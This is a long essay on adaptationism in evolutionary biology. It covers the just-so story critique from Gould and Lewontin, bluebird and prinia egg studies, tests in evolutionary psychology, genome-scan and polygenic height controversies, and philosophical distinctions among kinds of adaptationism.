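Critics call an adaptive explanation a just-so story if people accept it because it is plausible, without testing it against rivals. For example, nobody can watch an extinct bird brood its chicks, so people might accept that brooding evolved for warmth simply because the idea makes sense. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), a children's book that invents origins for the elephant's trunk and other animal features. Gould used the phrase in essays of the late 1970s, but Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015), in *How to Study Adaptation and Why to Do It That Way*, point out that the spandrels paper never uses it or mentions Kipling. Biologists often credit the phrase to that paper nonetheless, and Gould later did so himself.

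### The charge

"The Spandrels of San Marco" accuses biologists of two faults. When one adaptive story fails, they replace it with another without suspecting that they need a different kind of explanation. They also accept a story as soon as it is consistent with natural selection. A biologist who does both will never have to give up on adaptation, whatever the evidence. Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would object much less if adaptive explanations could at least be rejected for lack of evidence.

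Gould and Lewontin gave several examples of one adaptive explanation replacing another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles. Biologists also first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as signs of competition between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that all the newer explanations might be right. Antlers are a poor example for their argument, since naturalists can watch stags fight. Replacing a failed hypothesis with a similar one is normal in science, and it becomes a fault only if the researcher never considers any other kind of explanation.

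Sometimes a biologist had no replacement for a failed adaptive explanation but assumed that one existed. In 1978 Costa and Bisol looked for a link between genetic variation in deep-sea animals and the stability of their environment. They found none, and suggested that different groups of animals had different "adaptive strategies". Wallace had argued similarly about land snails that differ in colour and form but seem to live in the same surroundings. He thought that differences in plants, insects or sunshine too small for people to notice might matter a great deal to a snail. He may have been right about some snails, but no observation of their surroundings could have proved him wrong.

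### Barash's bluebirds

Gould and Lewontin's most detailed example is an experiment that David Barash published in 1976. Barash studied two nesting pairs of mountain bluebirds. While the male was away foraging, Barash mounted a stuffed male near the nest. When the real male returned, Barash counted its aggressive approaches to the model and to the female. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female had laid and twice afterwards.

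The first time, both males were very aggressive towards the model and less aggressive, but still substantially so, towards their mates. Aggression towards the model fell on the second and third occasions, and aggression towards the females fell almost to zero. Barash explained this by the risk of raising another male's young. Before the eggs are laid, a strange male near the nest may mean that the female has mated with him, and her mate may leave more offspring if he drives her away and finds another female. Once she has laid, an intruder can no longer father those eggs. Barash concluded that his results were consistent with an evolutionary interpretation.

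They were, but the males could also have got used to the model. By the second visit, each male had already met this motionless bird and found that it did nothing. In Barash's design, the males always saw the model for the first time before laying and again after laying, so he couldn't separate the effect of the eggs from the effect of familiarity. Gould and Lewontin suggested showing the model to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid:

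| What the male sees | If he is guarding paternity | If he gets used to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model three times, starting before laying | Aggression falls | Aggression falls |
| The model for the first time after laying | Little aggression | Strong aggression |

An observation supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true. If a fall in aggression had a probability of 0.9 under both the paternity and familiarity explanations, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1, and Barash's result couldn't favour either explanation, however many nests he observed. If strong aggression on a first meeting after laying had a probability of 0.1 under the paternity explanation and 0.9 under the familiarity explanation, seeing it once would favour familiarity by nine to one.

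In 1978 Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment, with some changes, on the closely related eastern bluebird. They hoped to confirm Barash's conclusion but could not. Males never approached their mates aggressively after inspecting the stuffed male, at any stage of nesting. The researchers had also added a stuffed female, which real females attacked more than males attacked the stuffed male, and one female flew off with its head during the third presentation.

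Morton and colleagues then proposed that replacement females might be common among mountain bluebirds and scarce among eastern ones. A male mountain bluebird that drove off a mate who might have been unfaithful would then find another more easily than an eastern male would. With this addition, they said, both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory, as they presumed any careful study would be. Gould and Lewontin asked "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

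When David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, the returning males were aggressive toward their mates before the eggs were laid but hardly at all afterwards. He interpreted the early aggression as an adaptation against cuckoldry. Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and saw no aggression toward mates. They suggested that replacement females were abundant in Barash's species and scarce in theirs, so only his males could risk losing a mate. They added that they presumed any careful study would give results consistent with evolutionary theory. "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" asks in reply what good a theory is if it cannot fail in careful study. That question is fair to the remark but less fair to the explanation about replacement females, which could easily have failed if someone had removed females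 of both species and timed how long the males took to find new mates. Morton and colleagues had no such evidence, and a simpler possibility was that the two males in Barash's study were too few to establish anything.

### Three different complaints

People who call an explanation a just-so story may mean that nobody could test it, that nobody has tested it, or that the test considered no rival explanation. Barash collected data that could have contradicted his hypothesis, since aggression might have risen after laying, but he dismissed the obvious rival explanation without testing it. The story about replacement females was testable, but nobody had tested it.

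A hypothesis is untestable if its supporters can fit it to any result. Lewontin mocked this fault when he joked that sociobiologists could count even a refusal to fight as aggression. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful check, which is to ask whether the hypothesis could still be true if its prediction turned out false. If it could, the prediction doesn't test it. The paper's example is the old idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. If an experimenter alters an animal and its offspring are normal, a supporter can reply that only changes from within are inherited. Supporters can't give that reply if their hypothesis says that offspring inherit changes caused by the environment.

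The lack of a rival explanation is probably the most common of these faults, and the hardest to notice, because the explanation offered may have passed a real test. Long necks help giraffes reach high leaves, but they also help males fight over females. If long necks evolved for fighting, females might have them only because they share the males' development. A flower that smells of rotting meat may attract flies to pollinate it or may repel grazing animals. Biologists have proposed six adaptive explanations for the armour plates of stickleback fish. In each case, showing that the trait has one of these effects does not rule out the other explanations.

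Critics also complain that such reasoning is circular. The only evidence that selection once favoured long-necked giraffes may be that giraffes now have long necks, which is the fact selection was supposed to explain. Olson and Arroyo-Santos reply that every explanation of this kind contains some circularity, because nobody can observe the ancestral population. Astronomers reason in the same way when they infer that the planet GJ 1214b has clouds because clouds would explain its featureless near-infrared spectrum. On this view, a solid explanation differs from a just-so story in the amount and variety of other evidence that supports it. This seems right, provided some of that evidence would have been surprising if the explanation were false.

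### Evolutionary psychologists' replies

The charge of telling just-so stories is most closely associated with evolutionary psychology, which developed in the late 1980s, after the spandrels paper. Evolutionary psychologists explain human behaviour by mental mechanisms that selection favoured in our ancestors. Fodor called such explanations "inherently post hoc" and parodied them by suggesting that we talk instead of waving our hands because our ancestors couldn't see one another in tall grass. DeBruine (2009), in *Beyond just-so stories*, answered that evolutionary theories had led researchers to predictions that others would never have thought of.

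Costello and colleagues make a different reply. They describe three hypotheses from their own field that they think the evidence has refuted.

The best-known hypothesis is that women prefer men with signs of "good genes", such as masculine faces, on the fertile days of their cycle. Early studies found this shift. In 2014, one review of 50 studies found small shifts, but another of 58 found no significant ones. Later researchers measured hormones instead of asking women to count days. In a study of 584 women, fertility had no detectable effect on the preference for masculine faces. In another, 157 women found men in general more attractive on fertile days, but the increase was no larger for masculine men. Some of the hypothesis's originators conceded in 2023 that the early claims had been "too bullish", though they doubted that every such shift was zero.

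Another hypothesis was that men evolved a lower threshold for committing rape when they lack other chances to reproduce. In a survey of 156 young heterosexual men, those with more consensual partners were more likely to admit using force, and expected income made no difference. Two later studies had similar results. These findings rely on men reporting their own crimes, but the hypothesis predicted that men with fewer partners would be more likely to use force.

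The third is E. O. Wilson's 1975 suggestion that genes for male homosexuality persist because gay men help their relatives to raise children. That help would have to make up for the children the men don't have themselves. A child carries half of a man's genes, and a full sibling's child carries a quarter on average, so a man who would otherwise have had two children has to help produce more than four extra nieces and nephews. Researchers found somewhat more generosity towards nieces and nephews among the fa'afafine of Samoa, who are male, attracted to men and live as a distinct gender. They found no such difference between gay and heterosexual men in Canada, Japan, Spain, Britain or the United States, and in one study gay men gave less money to their siblings.

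These cases are good evidence that hypotheses in evolutionary psychology can be tested, but a weaker answer to the complaint about rival explanations. Each hypothesis failed because the behaviour it predicted did not appear. Even when the predicted behaviour does appear, people may have learned it, or it may be a by-product of another mental ability. Costello and colleagues accept that an experiment can show that a mental mechanism exists and works as predicted, but can't show on its own that the mechanism evolved by selection. They therefore want evidence from several sources, including other cultures, other species and child development.

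Evolutionary psychologists often rely on signs of design. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, gives the example of Devendra Singh's proposal that men have a mental mechanism for detecting a woman's waist-to-hip ratio. Singh found that men preferred a ratio near 0.7, and argued that the preference evolved because it led them to fertile mates. Biologists who study adaptation usually also want to know whether individuals with the trait leave more descendants than individuals without it. That comparison is difficult here because evolutionary psychologists hold that such mechanisms are universal and no longer under selection, so there may be nobody without the mechanism.

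The philosopher Subrena Smith went further, arguing in 2020 that evolutionary psychology is impossible because nobody can match a mental mechanism in people today with one that selection favoured in their ancestors. ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible* replies that she calls one example of evolved psychology "highly plausible", and that much of the field's work resembles it. If the resemblance is real, the difficulty of making such a match varies from one mechanism to another.

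### When a failed prediction should count

Costello and colleagues also defend revising a hypothesis when a prediction fails. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described a research programme as a core of basic assumptions surrounded by a "protective belt" of hypotheses that researchers may change. In evolutionary psychology the core is natural selection. If a prediction about mate choice fails, for example, researchers change something in the belt and don't reject natural selection.

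One of their examples concerns gossip. In 1990 Buss and Dedden predicted that spreading rumours of a rival's promiscuity would put off potential mates in every context. In 1996 Schmitt and Buss found that the tactic worked for women whose rivals were seeking long-term partners, but could backfire when men wanted a brief affair, because the rumour made the rival seem more available. The psychologists revised the prediction but kept the theory of mating behind it.

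This looks a lot like what Morton and colleagues did with the bluebirds, but their revision accommodated a failure without leading to new predictions. Lakatos thought a revision was progress only if it led to new predictions and some of them succeeded. The revised account of gossip uses a difference between long-term and short-term preferences that psychologists can measure separately, just as Jun Abe's revised account of *Melittobia* wasps led to a prediction about females that had flown to new hosts.

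The same standard applies to the work on women's fertile days. Costello and colleagues leave open the possibility that researchers may refine the hypothesis, and say that some have already tried to separate it from the prediction that preferences shift at ovulation. Refining it is reasonable if the new version makes another risky prediction, but Gould and Lewontin's charge applies if supporters only drop the one that failed.

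### What each kind of test can show

New predictions are most valuable when they concern cases that the theory's author did not use in building it. In 1972 Robert Trivers argued that the sex that invests more in its young should be choosier about mates, and the other should compete harder for them. In most animals females invest more, and their choosiness was already known. But the argument also implies that the roles should reverse where males invest more. This happens in Mormon crickets, in red phalaropes (a wading bird) and in some pipefish and seahorses, where females compete for choosy males. An explanation that depended on something peculiar to females would not have predicted this. Even a successful prediction may also follow from a rival explanation, as Barash's did.

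Comparisons between species can show whether a trait tends to evolve in the circumstances where it is supposed to help, but related species are not independent evidence. Suppose that ten bird species with patterned eggs all suffer from parasites that lay eggs in their nests, and ten species with plain eggs do not. If the ten patterned species inherited both their eggs and their parasites from one ancestor, the pattern across all 20 species may come from the two things changing together just once, which could be a coincidence.

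Biologists therefore use family trees to count separate evolutionary changes, with methods that spread after a 1985 paper by Joe Felsenstein. In a simple version, they find ten pairs of closely related species, with no overlap between pairs on the tree, in which only one species has parasites. If parasites made no difference, the parasitised species would have the more patterned eggs in about five pairs. The probability of nine or more by chance would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. The tree can also show whether the patterned eggs came before the parasites. Even a good comparison can't rule out a third factor associated with both parasites and patterned eggs, or a developmental process that makes the same form appear repeatedly.

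Experiments and measurements within a population can show that a trait affects reproduction now. Olson and Arroyo-Santos praise a 2003 study by Steven Travers and colleagues of jewelweed, whose flowers have a tube of nectar, called a spur, that can be nearly straight or strongly curved. Travers's team self-pollinated plants and found that offspring tended to have spurs like their parents'. Hummingbirds stayed longer at flowers with more curved spurs and carried away more pollen, so selection could act on curvature today. To find out whether selection originally produced curved spurs, biologists would want to know whether such spurs tend to evolve in lineages that hummingbirds pollinate.

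An optimality model can also explain why one form works better than another. When a fish swims, water presses in on its head and pulls outwards on its flanks. The pressure is neutral somewhere in between, and an eye there would be distorted least. Fish eyes tend to be at this point. Olson and Arroyo-Santos think chance is a very unlikely explanation, but another possibility is that the brain and jaws might leave no room for the eye elsewhere. A stronger test would compare fish with differently shaped heads to see whether eye position varies with the point of neutral pressure.

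This is why a test must include non-adaptive explanations from the start, each with its own predictions. Without an estimate of how much change to expect from drift, like the one in the study of the human chin, a biologist can't tell whether selection is needed to explain the observed change. Orzack and Sober proposed a way to test optimality models against rivals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes biologists for still publishing claims that a trait is optimal without specifying any alternative.

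### The eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia

One adaptive explanation that has passed several of these tests concerns the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird. Their swirls, speckles and background colours differ from one female to the next. Charles Swynnerton, a naturalist who knew the birds in Africa, suggested that the markings were like signatures, while European naturalists took them for camouflage. The cuckoo finch lays in the nests of other birds, especially prinias, instead of building its own, and a prinia that can recognise her own eggs can throw out the finch's.

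If the eggs are camouflaged, they should match the nest, and there is no reason to expect neighbouring females to lay very different ones. Signatures, however, have to differ between females, and they work best if all of one female's eggs look alike.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay on evidence written for AI researchers, draws on Nick Davies's book *Cuckoo* to summarize what ornithologists have since found. It reports that birds often targeted by brood parasites have more individual markings than other birds, and that egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where birds have lived with these parasites longest, than in Europe. The comparison between continents is weak because it covers only a few, which differ in many other ways. The essay also wrongly says that North America has no birds that depend on other birds' nests, when it has cowbirds.

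Introduced birds provide better evidence. When people took parasitised species to islands without parasites, the birds' eggs gradually lost their intricate markings over generations. This is close to an experiment in which the parasites are removed. Drift might also explain the loss, because a handful of founders brings only a few of the original patterns, so eggs on an island would vary less between females even if signatures had no use. The same outcome on several islands would be harder to attribute to chance, especially if each female's own eggs also became less alike, since having few founders gives no reason to expect that change.

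The whole explanation depends on prinias using the markings, and an experiment has tested this directly. In Zambia, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens moved eggs between prinia nests and reported in 2010 that females were more likely to reject a foreign egg the more it differed from their own in colour and pattern. Barash's explanation of bluebird behaviour rested on only one kind of evidence, which the rival explanation accounted for equally well. For the prinia, a supporter of camouflage would need separate explanations for the differences between females, the rejected eggs and the changes on islands.

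### Stories about genomes

Geneticists now search whole genomes for signs of past selection, but this can still leave room for storytelling. A scan usually produces a list of genes. Researchers then look up what the genes do, and if many are involved in, say, immunity or smell, they often take this as evidence that the scan worked.

In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling* (2012), Pavlos Pavlidis and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated genomes that had evolved without any selection. Scans for selection could produce extremely high rates of false positives. The researchers could also use the functions of the genes in the falsely identified regions to construct a sensible biological story about why selection had favoured those genes.

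If a genome scan for selection covers 10,000 genes and the researcher keeps the most extreme 1 per cent, the list will have 100 genes even if selection favoured none of them. If the researcher then tests whether the list has more genes than expected from any of 500 functional categories, using the usual 5 per cent threshold without correction, about 25 categories will stand out by chance. A few of these will nearly always suggest an adaptive story. A plausible function is therefore poor evidence that a gene was under selection, because researchers can also find one for genes that were not.

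Adaptive explanations can go wrong even when they rest on real data, as happened with European height. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Thousands of alleles affect height, each by a tiny amount. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the genomes of tall and short people, then add them up to predict a population's average height. Several studies found that the predictions differed between north and south by more than drift could explain, and concluded that selection had favoured height in the north.

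According to *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* (2021), most of these studies took their estimates from a single source, the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 studies. Combining people from many places can make an allele appear to affect height when it doesn't. Suppose that northerners are 4 centimetres taller because of their diet, and that an allele with no effect on height makes up 60 per cent of copies in the north and 40 per cent in the south. In a pooled sample with equal numbers from each region, people with more copies of the allele will be more likely to be northerners, and so will be taller on average. Each copy will appear to add nearly 0.8 centimetres.

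Geneticists correct for ancestry, which makes the errors much smaller, but those that remain are still biased in the same direction. Suppose the correction leaves a false effect of 0.005 centimetres per copy, and the same difference in frequency applies to 1,000 alleles, so a northerner carries on average 0.4 more copies of each. The false effects then add 0.005 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 2 centimetres to the predicted height difference. Repeating the analysis with the same estimates repeats the error, so several studies with matching results were much less independent than they seemed.

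In 2019 two groups redid the analysis with the UK Biobank, a large collection of data from people in Britain whose ancestry was more uniform. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found that the evidence for selection became much weaker or disappeared. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion, but found a small sign of selection within Britain among the alleles most strongly linked to height. This sign remained when the group estimated the effects from siblings. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019), a commentary on both papers, called for great care with claims of this kind.

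Siblings have the same ancestors, so a difference in height between a brother and sister can't be due to one coming from the north and the other from the south. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) used siblings in a larger test of whether the alleles most clearly linked to height also had the strongest signs of selection for tallness over the past 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.022 in ordinary population data and 0.012 among siblings, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.020 for the sibling result.

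The remaining correlation, a little over half of the original, is probably not zero. This is evidence that selection recently favoured taller people slightly, but the original claim was that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. Even the smaller claim is unsettled, because the evidence from changes in allele frequency over time disappeared once researchers allowed for relatedness.

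## What adaptationism claims in general

Even if selection did make some Europeans taller, that would not show how much of evolution selection explains. Biologists can agree about height, dung flies and the human chin and still disagree about adaptationism, because they use the word for several general claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three:

- Empirical adaptationism: selection is the dominant cause of evolution. There are few constraints on the variation available to it, so biologists can largely predict and explain how organisms evolve by considering selection alone.
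- Explanatory adaptationism: the central question of biology is why organisms look designed and fit their surroundings, and selection is the answer.
- Methodological adaptationism: the best way to study organisms is to look for adaptation and good design.

### Who holds which claim

A biologist can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Richard Dawkins is Godfrey-Smith's main example of someone who defends the explanatory claim without needing the empirical one. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins treats apparent design as biology's great problem. He also sees no threat in Kimura's neutral theory. His position would still hold if selection explained only 1 per cent of changes in DNA, but that 1 per cent built eyes and wings. He wrote that non-adaptive change may matter, but "only in the boring parts of evolution". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, cites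 his earlier book *The Selfish Gene* as an example of holding all three claims.

The encyclopedia lists Ernst Mayr, one of the biologists who united Darwin's theory with genetics in the 1940s, as accepting the explanatory and methodological claims but explicitly rejecting the empirical one. George Williams may have thought highly of selection's power, but he gave the opposite advice about method, telling biologists not to invoke adaptation until they had to. Kimura objected to ranking biological questions by their connection with adaptation. When people told him that neutral mutations were unimportant because they had nothing to do with adaptation, he answered that "what is important in science is to find the truth".

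Kimura's answer raises a difficulty for the explanatory claim. People find eyes more impressive than toenails, but toenails also evolved, and Godfrey-Smith asks why a biologist's sense of wonder should make the question of how eyes evolved objectively bigger. Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett answer that apparent design was the best reason for believing in a designer before Darwin, and selection removed that reason. Godfrey-Smith accepts this but thinks it shows why selection matters to philosophy and the scientific view of the world, not that selection is any stronger in actual populations. Gould and Williams also thought that the best evolutionary reply to the argument for a designer uses bad design as well as good, so even to answer that argument, a biologist needs the cases where selection did not produce the ideal form.

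The philosopher Tim Lewens later distinguished seven types of adaptationism. His most useful addition, which Novick discusses, separates the claim that selection drives evolution from the claim that organisms are well designed. He imagines an animal that runs on its hind legs and would do best with long legs and short arms, but can only grow four long limbs or four short ones. If selection spreads the long-limbed form through the population, it explains the change, but the animal still has arms that get in its way.

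### Testing the empirical claim trait by trait

Biologists would have to compare selection with other causes for many traits to find out whether it is the dominant cause of evolution. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) proposes a way to do this. It distinguishes three claims a biologist may make when explaining a trait by selection: that selection played some role, that it was an important cause, or that it is a sufficient explanation and the trait is the best one available. The paper defines adaptationism as the claim that selection is sufficient in this last sense for most nonmolecular traits.

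Selection can play a role without being important. If a mutation's effect on fitness is so slight that drift outweighs it, a biologist who ignored selection would predict the outcome just as well. Selection can also be important without being sufficient, as in sickle-cell anaemia, where the way genes are inherited keeps the fittest phenotype from spreading to everyone.

For each trait, a biologist builds a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic limits. The biologist then compares it with a richer model that includes some of these factors. If the richer model doesn't predict the data significantly better, selection is a sufficient explanation of that trait. After testing enough traits, biologists count how often selection was sufficient.

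Orzack and Sober also require the model to fit individuals. Suppose it predicts that every wasp does best by producing 25 per cent sons. If half the wasps produce 10 per cent and the other half 40 per cent, the average matches the prediction but no individual wasp does. The inherited differences that Orzack found between lines of *Nasonia* count against optimality for this reason. Godfrey-Smith's empirical claim is less demanding, because he does not count a stable mixture of types as evidence against adaptationism if selection itself maintains it.

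A richer model that contains the simpler one can never fit the data worse, so the comparison has to penalise complexity. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins mention one common measure, the Akaike information criterion:

*AIC = 2k − 2 ln L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities that the biologist estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The lower score wins. With invented figures, the results for one trait might be:

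| Model | *k* | ln *L* | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 2 | −50 | 104 |
| Selection, drift and genetic limits | 5 | −48 | 106 |
| Drift only | 2 | −50 | 104 |

This trait would count in favour of adaptationism because the selection-only model beats the richer one, even though a model with only drift does equally well. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher raised this objection in 1996 in *Testing Adaptationism*, where they called both the hypothesis and the method of testing it "seriously flawed". Orzack and Sober say that a biologist needs more evidence when rival explanations fit equally well, but they left this out of their main statement of the test. Godfrey-Smith would instead compare models of similar complexity, some based on selection and others on drift or the rules of growth. The trait would then support neither side until someone found data that the two simple models predicted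 differently.

Brandon and Rausher also pointed out that whether selection is a sufficient explanation depends on when the model starts. Suppose a population has three variants, and the best one disappears by chance while it is still rare. The second best then spreads. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the model starts after the loss, but not if it starts before. Drift removes most beneficial mutations while they are still rare. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting the model when all the relevant variants exist.

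### Whether anyone could count the results

Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, accepts that starting point for a single trait but argues that it prevents results for different traits from being added up. In a laboratory experiment that began in 1988, one population of *Escherichia coli* had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen by 2003, so a model of that trait would cover less than two decades. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, has eyes suited to the narrow band of light that reaches it, and may have begun adapting to deep water 200 million years ago. Under Orzack and Sober's rule, each case counts once. Weighting the cases by time would not help, because a model that fits the end result doesn't show that selection was equally powerful throughout the 200 million years.

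Orzack and Sober suggested that 40 or 50 good studies might settle the matter, and that 45 successes out of 50 would vindicate adaptationism. Zhang complains that they never justified these numbers, but the sample size matters less than how the traits are chosen. If someone drew 50 traits at random and selection was sufficient for 45, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion among all traits would run from about 78 to 97 per cent, well above half. But drawing traits at random is difficult because biologists have no agreed way to divide organisms into traits. The traits they have already studied are a poor substitute, since people who study foraging and sex ratios often chose them because selection was likely to matter there. A high rate of success would partly reflect that choice.

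Zhang notes that nobody had carried out the proposal 28 years after it was made, and he recommends giving up the question. He compares it to asking for the centre of gravity of all the socks on Earth, which someone might be curious about but which would have no scientific value. His argument works well against counting all traits in all organisms, but it is much weaker against a count within a defined group. Biologists could list the parasitoid wasps whose sex ratios they can measure, sample them fairly and report how often selection alone predicts the ratio. The result would apply only to wasps, but Zhang does not object to generalisations of limited scope, such as Allen's rule that warm-blooded animals tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills in colder climates.

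Comparing species is another way to measure the power of selection. Godfrey-Smith suggests finding a species that is more closely related to one species but lives more like another, and asking which it resembles more. A dolphin is more closely related to a cow than to a shark, but its outline is more like a shark's, which suggests that selection for swimming outweighed ancestry. However, it breathes with lungs and feeds its young milk, as a cow does. The answer differs between traits of the same animal, which is a reason to doubt that a single figure for the power of selection would mean much.

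### Drift across a valley

Zhang also considers a weaker empirical claim, that selection is usually the most important of several causes of a trait. He argues that in many cases there is no sensible way to rank the causes. His best example comes from Sewall Wright's theory of species divided into small groups.

Two mutations might together make an animal fitter even though the first is slightly harmful on its own. Biologists picture this as two hills with a valley between them, with height representing fitness. Selection pushes populations uphill, which keeps a large population on the lower hill. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent per copy has effectively no chance of becoming fixed in a population of 10,000. In a group of 50, its chance is about 0.3 per cent, roughly a third of a neutral mutation's. If it arises once in each of 300 such groups, it will become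 fixed by chance in about one of them. The second mutation is then useful in that group, and selection can spread it. Migrants may then carry the combination to the other groups.

The species needed drift to leave the lower hill and probably needed selection to climb the higher one. Zhang concludes that neither cause was more important than the other. He cites an experiment on flour beetles and field studies of plants, insects and frogs as evidence that such crossings happen, although Wright's theory has had critics as well as supporters.

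The example also poses a problem for Orzack and Sober's test. A selection-only model that includes both the old and new forms correctly predicts that the new one will win. As Novick notes, it would predict the same for a single well-mixed population in which both forms were present from the start. The model succeeds in both cases, even though only the first population needed drift to reach the higher hill.

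Zhang's conclusion holds for a single population, but biologists can often compare several. If species divided into small groups regularly reached the higher hill and undivided species did not, the division would explain the difference, even though selection acted in all of them. This claim is narrower than "drift was more important", but biologists could test it, unlike the ranking of causes.

### Whether to look for design first

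Biologists have to decide how to begin studying a trait, whatever the evidence about selection's overall power. In a 1983 reply to Gould and Lewontin, Mayr defended the adaptationist approach mainly for its "great heuristic value", meaning its usefulness in making discoveries. He said that for centuries every advance in physiology had been based on asking what a structure is for. "Every" is surely too strong, and the history he cites also supports a different method from adaptationism. For most of those centuries nobody had heard of natural selection, and physiologists were asking about an organ's present use, which a biologist can discover without knowing why the organ evolved.

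Mayr also claimed that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives were "ultimately based on natural selection" and were therefore legitimate parts of the adaptationist programme. The first alternative on their list was drift without selection, so his claim can't be right as it stands. Selection does play a part in the others. For example, when selection for small teeth leaves a chin sticking out, it is one of the causes of the chin. Novick finds Mayr's reply both sensible and outrageous. It is sensible for someone who wants to know where selection was at work, but it leaves out Gould and Lewontin's interest in how the parts of a jaw are connected.

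Dennett went further than Mayr, writing in 1995 that "adaptationist thinking is not optional" and that biochemistry and medicine would collapse without it. He defended the practice of assuming that a puzzling feature is well designed and then working out what it is for. He said that biologists baffled by an apparent flaw had repeatedly found that the design was better than they had realized. For example, the sex ratios of *Melittobia* wasps looked like a mistake until Jun Abe and his colleagues explained them.

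But a list of successes doesn't show how often the method fails. Hans Kruuk assumed that the female hyena's genitals must have a purpose, and the greeting ceremony seemed to be it. The claim that biologists have no alternative is also risky. Godfrey-Smith recalls Immanuel Kant's 1790 declaration that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design. Darwin published his theory less than seventy years later.

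The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who defended the by-product account of female orgasm, proposes that researchers start by asking which evolutionary factors account for a trait's form and distribution, rather than what its function is. If a researcher asks what female orgasm is for, "nothing, it exists because of selection on men" looks like a failure to find the answer, and the natural next step is to try another function. Lloyd complains that this approach has no rule for when to stop looking for a function and makes evidence for other kinds of cause hard to weigh. Under her question, the by-product account is a possible answer from the start.

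Her question is the better one when a researcher already has several kinds of explanation to compare, but it gives less guidance about what to measure first. Looking for design can reveal hidden limits by exposing a gap between the best design and the real animal. Godfrey-Smith credits this argument partly to Kim Sterelny. The approach works only if the researcher is prepared to treat the gap as evidence of something other than a further hidden advantage.

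Biologists can also use models of good design without believing that selection explains everything. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes using these models to claim that selection was the only important influence on an outcome (the strong use) from using them only to represent selection's part in it correctly (the weak use). She thinks biologists seldom intend the strong use. Sober (2024), in *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory*, suggests that biology may benefit if some researchers are methodological adaptationists, even if it would suffer if all of them were.

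### How closely one looks

Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins propose that adaptationists and their critics often disagree because they look at evolution at different scales. They extend the picture of hills and valleys to a whole landscape and imagine viewing it at three scales.

Viewed from far away, each population is a dot on an adaptive landscape that is mostly empty. Organisms have tried only a tiny fraction of the conceivable ways of living, and ancestry, development and chance seem to explain which ones. At a middle distance, one or a few hills are visible. Many biologists expect to find a population at or near the top of one, so selection seems to explain its position well. Up close, each population is a scatter of individuals. Mutation, drift and the reshuffling of genes in each generation are conspicuous at this scale, and they often keep individuals away from the top.

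Sickle-cell anaemia looks different depending on the timescale. From one generation to the next, inheritance keeps undoing adaptation by breaking up the protective combination of one normal and one sickle allele. Over a longer period, the sickle allele is the beginning of a solution to malaria, because a copying mistake might one day put both versions on the same chromosome, so that a parent could pass them on together. Over a still longer period, people could have evolved a very different immune system that made malaria harmless. They haven't, partly because of their ancestry and partly because the parasite keeps evolving too.

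The proposal also fits the research on parasitoid wasps, where a biologist can accept claims at different scales without contradiction. The differences between lines of *Nasonia* appear at a small scale on the landscape, and Hamilton's formula works best at an intermediate one. The question of why wasps can choose the sex of each egg at all concerns a much larger region.

Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins admit that the landscape is not fully coherent, since nobody can measure the fitness of an elephant and a jellyfish on one scale. Their proposal also leaves many disputes unresolved. For example, people who disagree about whether selection favoured the human chin or it is a by-product of smaller teeth are looking at the same lineage over the same period. Viewing that lineage from a different distance cannot make both sides right, and only evidence about jaws can settle the dispute.

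### Whether every form rests on one

Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* (2026) that the explanatory claim is the only real kind of adaptationism. She grants that the three claims are logically independent. Her point is that people who defend the empirical or methodological claim always end up relying on the explanatory one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim is a form of adaptationism only if it rules out adaptationism's rivals, such as structuralism, which explains form by the rules of growth.
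2. On a modest reading, the empirical claim is that selection explains why a trait replaced the other variants that were available. A structuralist can accept that and still ask why those variants were available.
3. On a bolder reading, selection explains the trait as such. But then the question about available variants must matter less, and to say so is to rank biological questions.
4. The methodological claim divides in the same way. Looking for design may be a good way to find adaptations, which a structuralist can accept. It is the best way to do evolutionary research in general only if finding adaptations is the main goal.
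5. So every form that rules out structuralism depends on the explanatory claim.

Novick also thinks that the explanatory claim is indefensible, so she would abandon adaptationism altogether and put nothing in its place.

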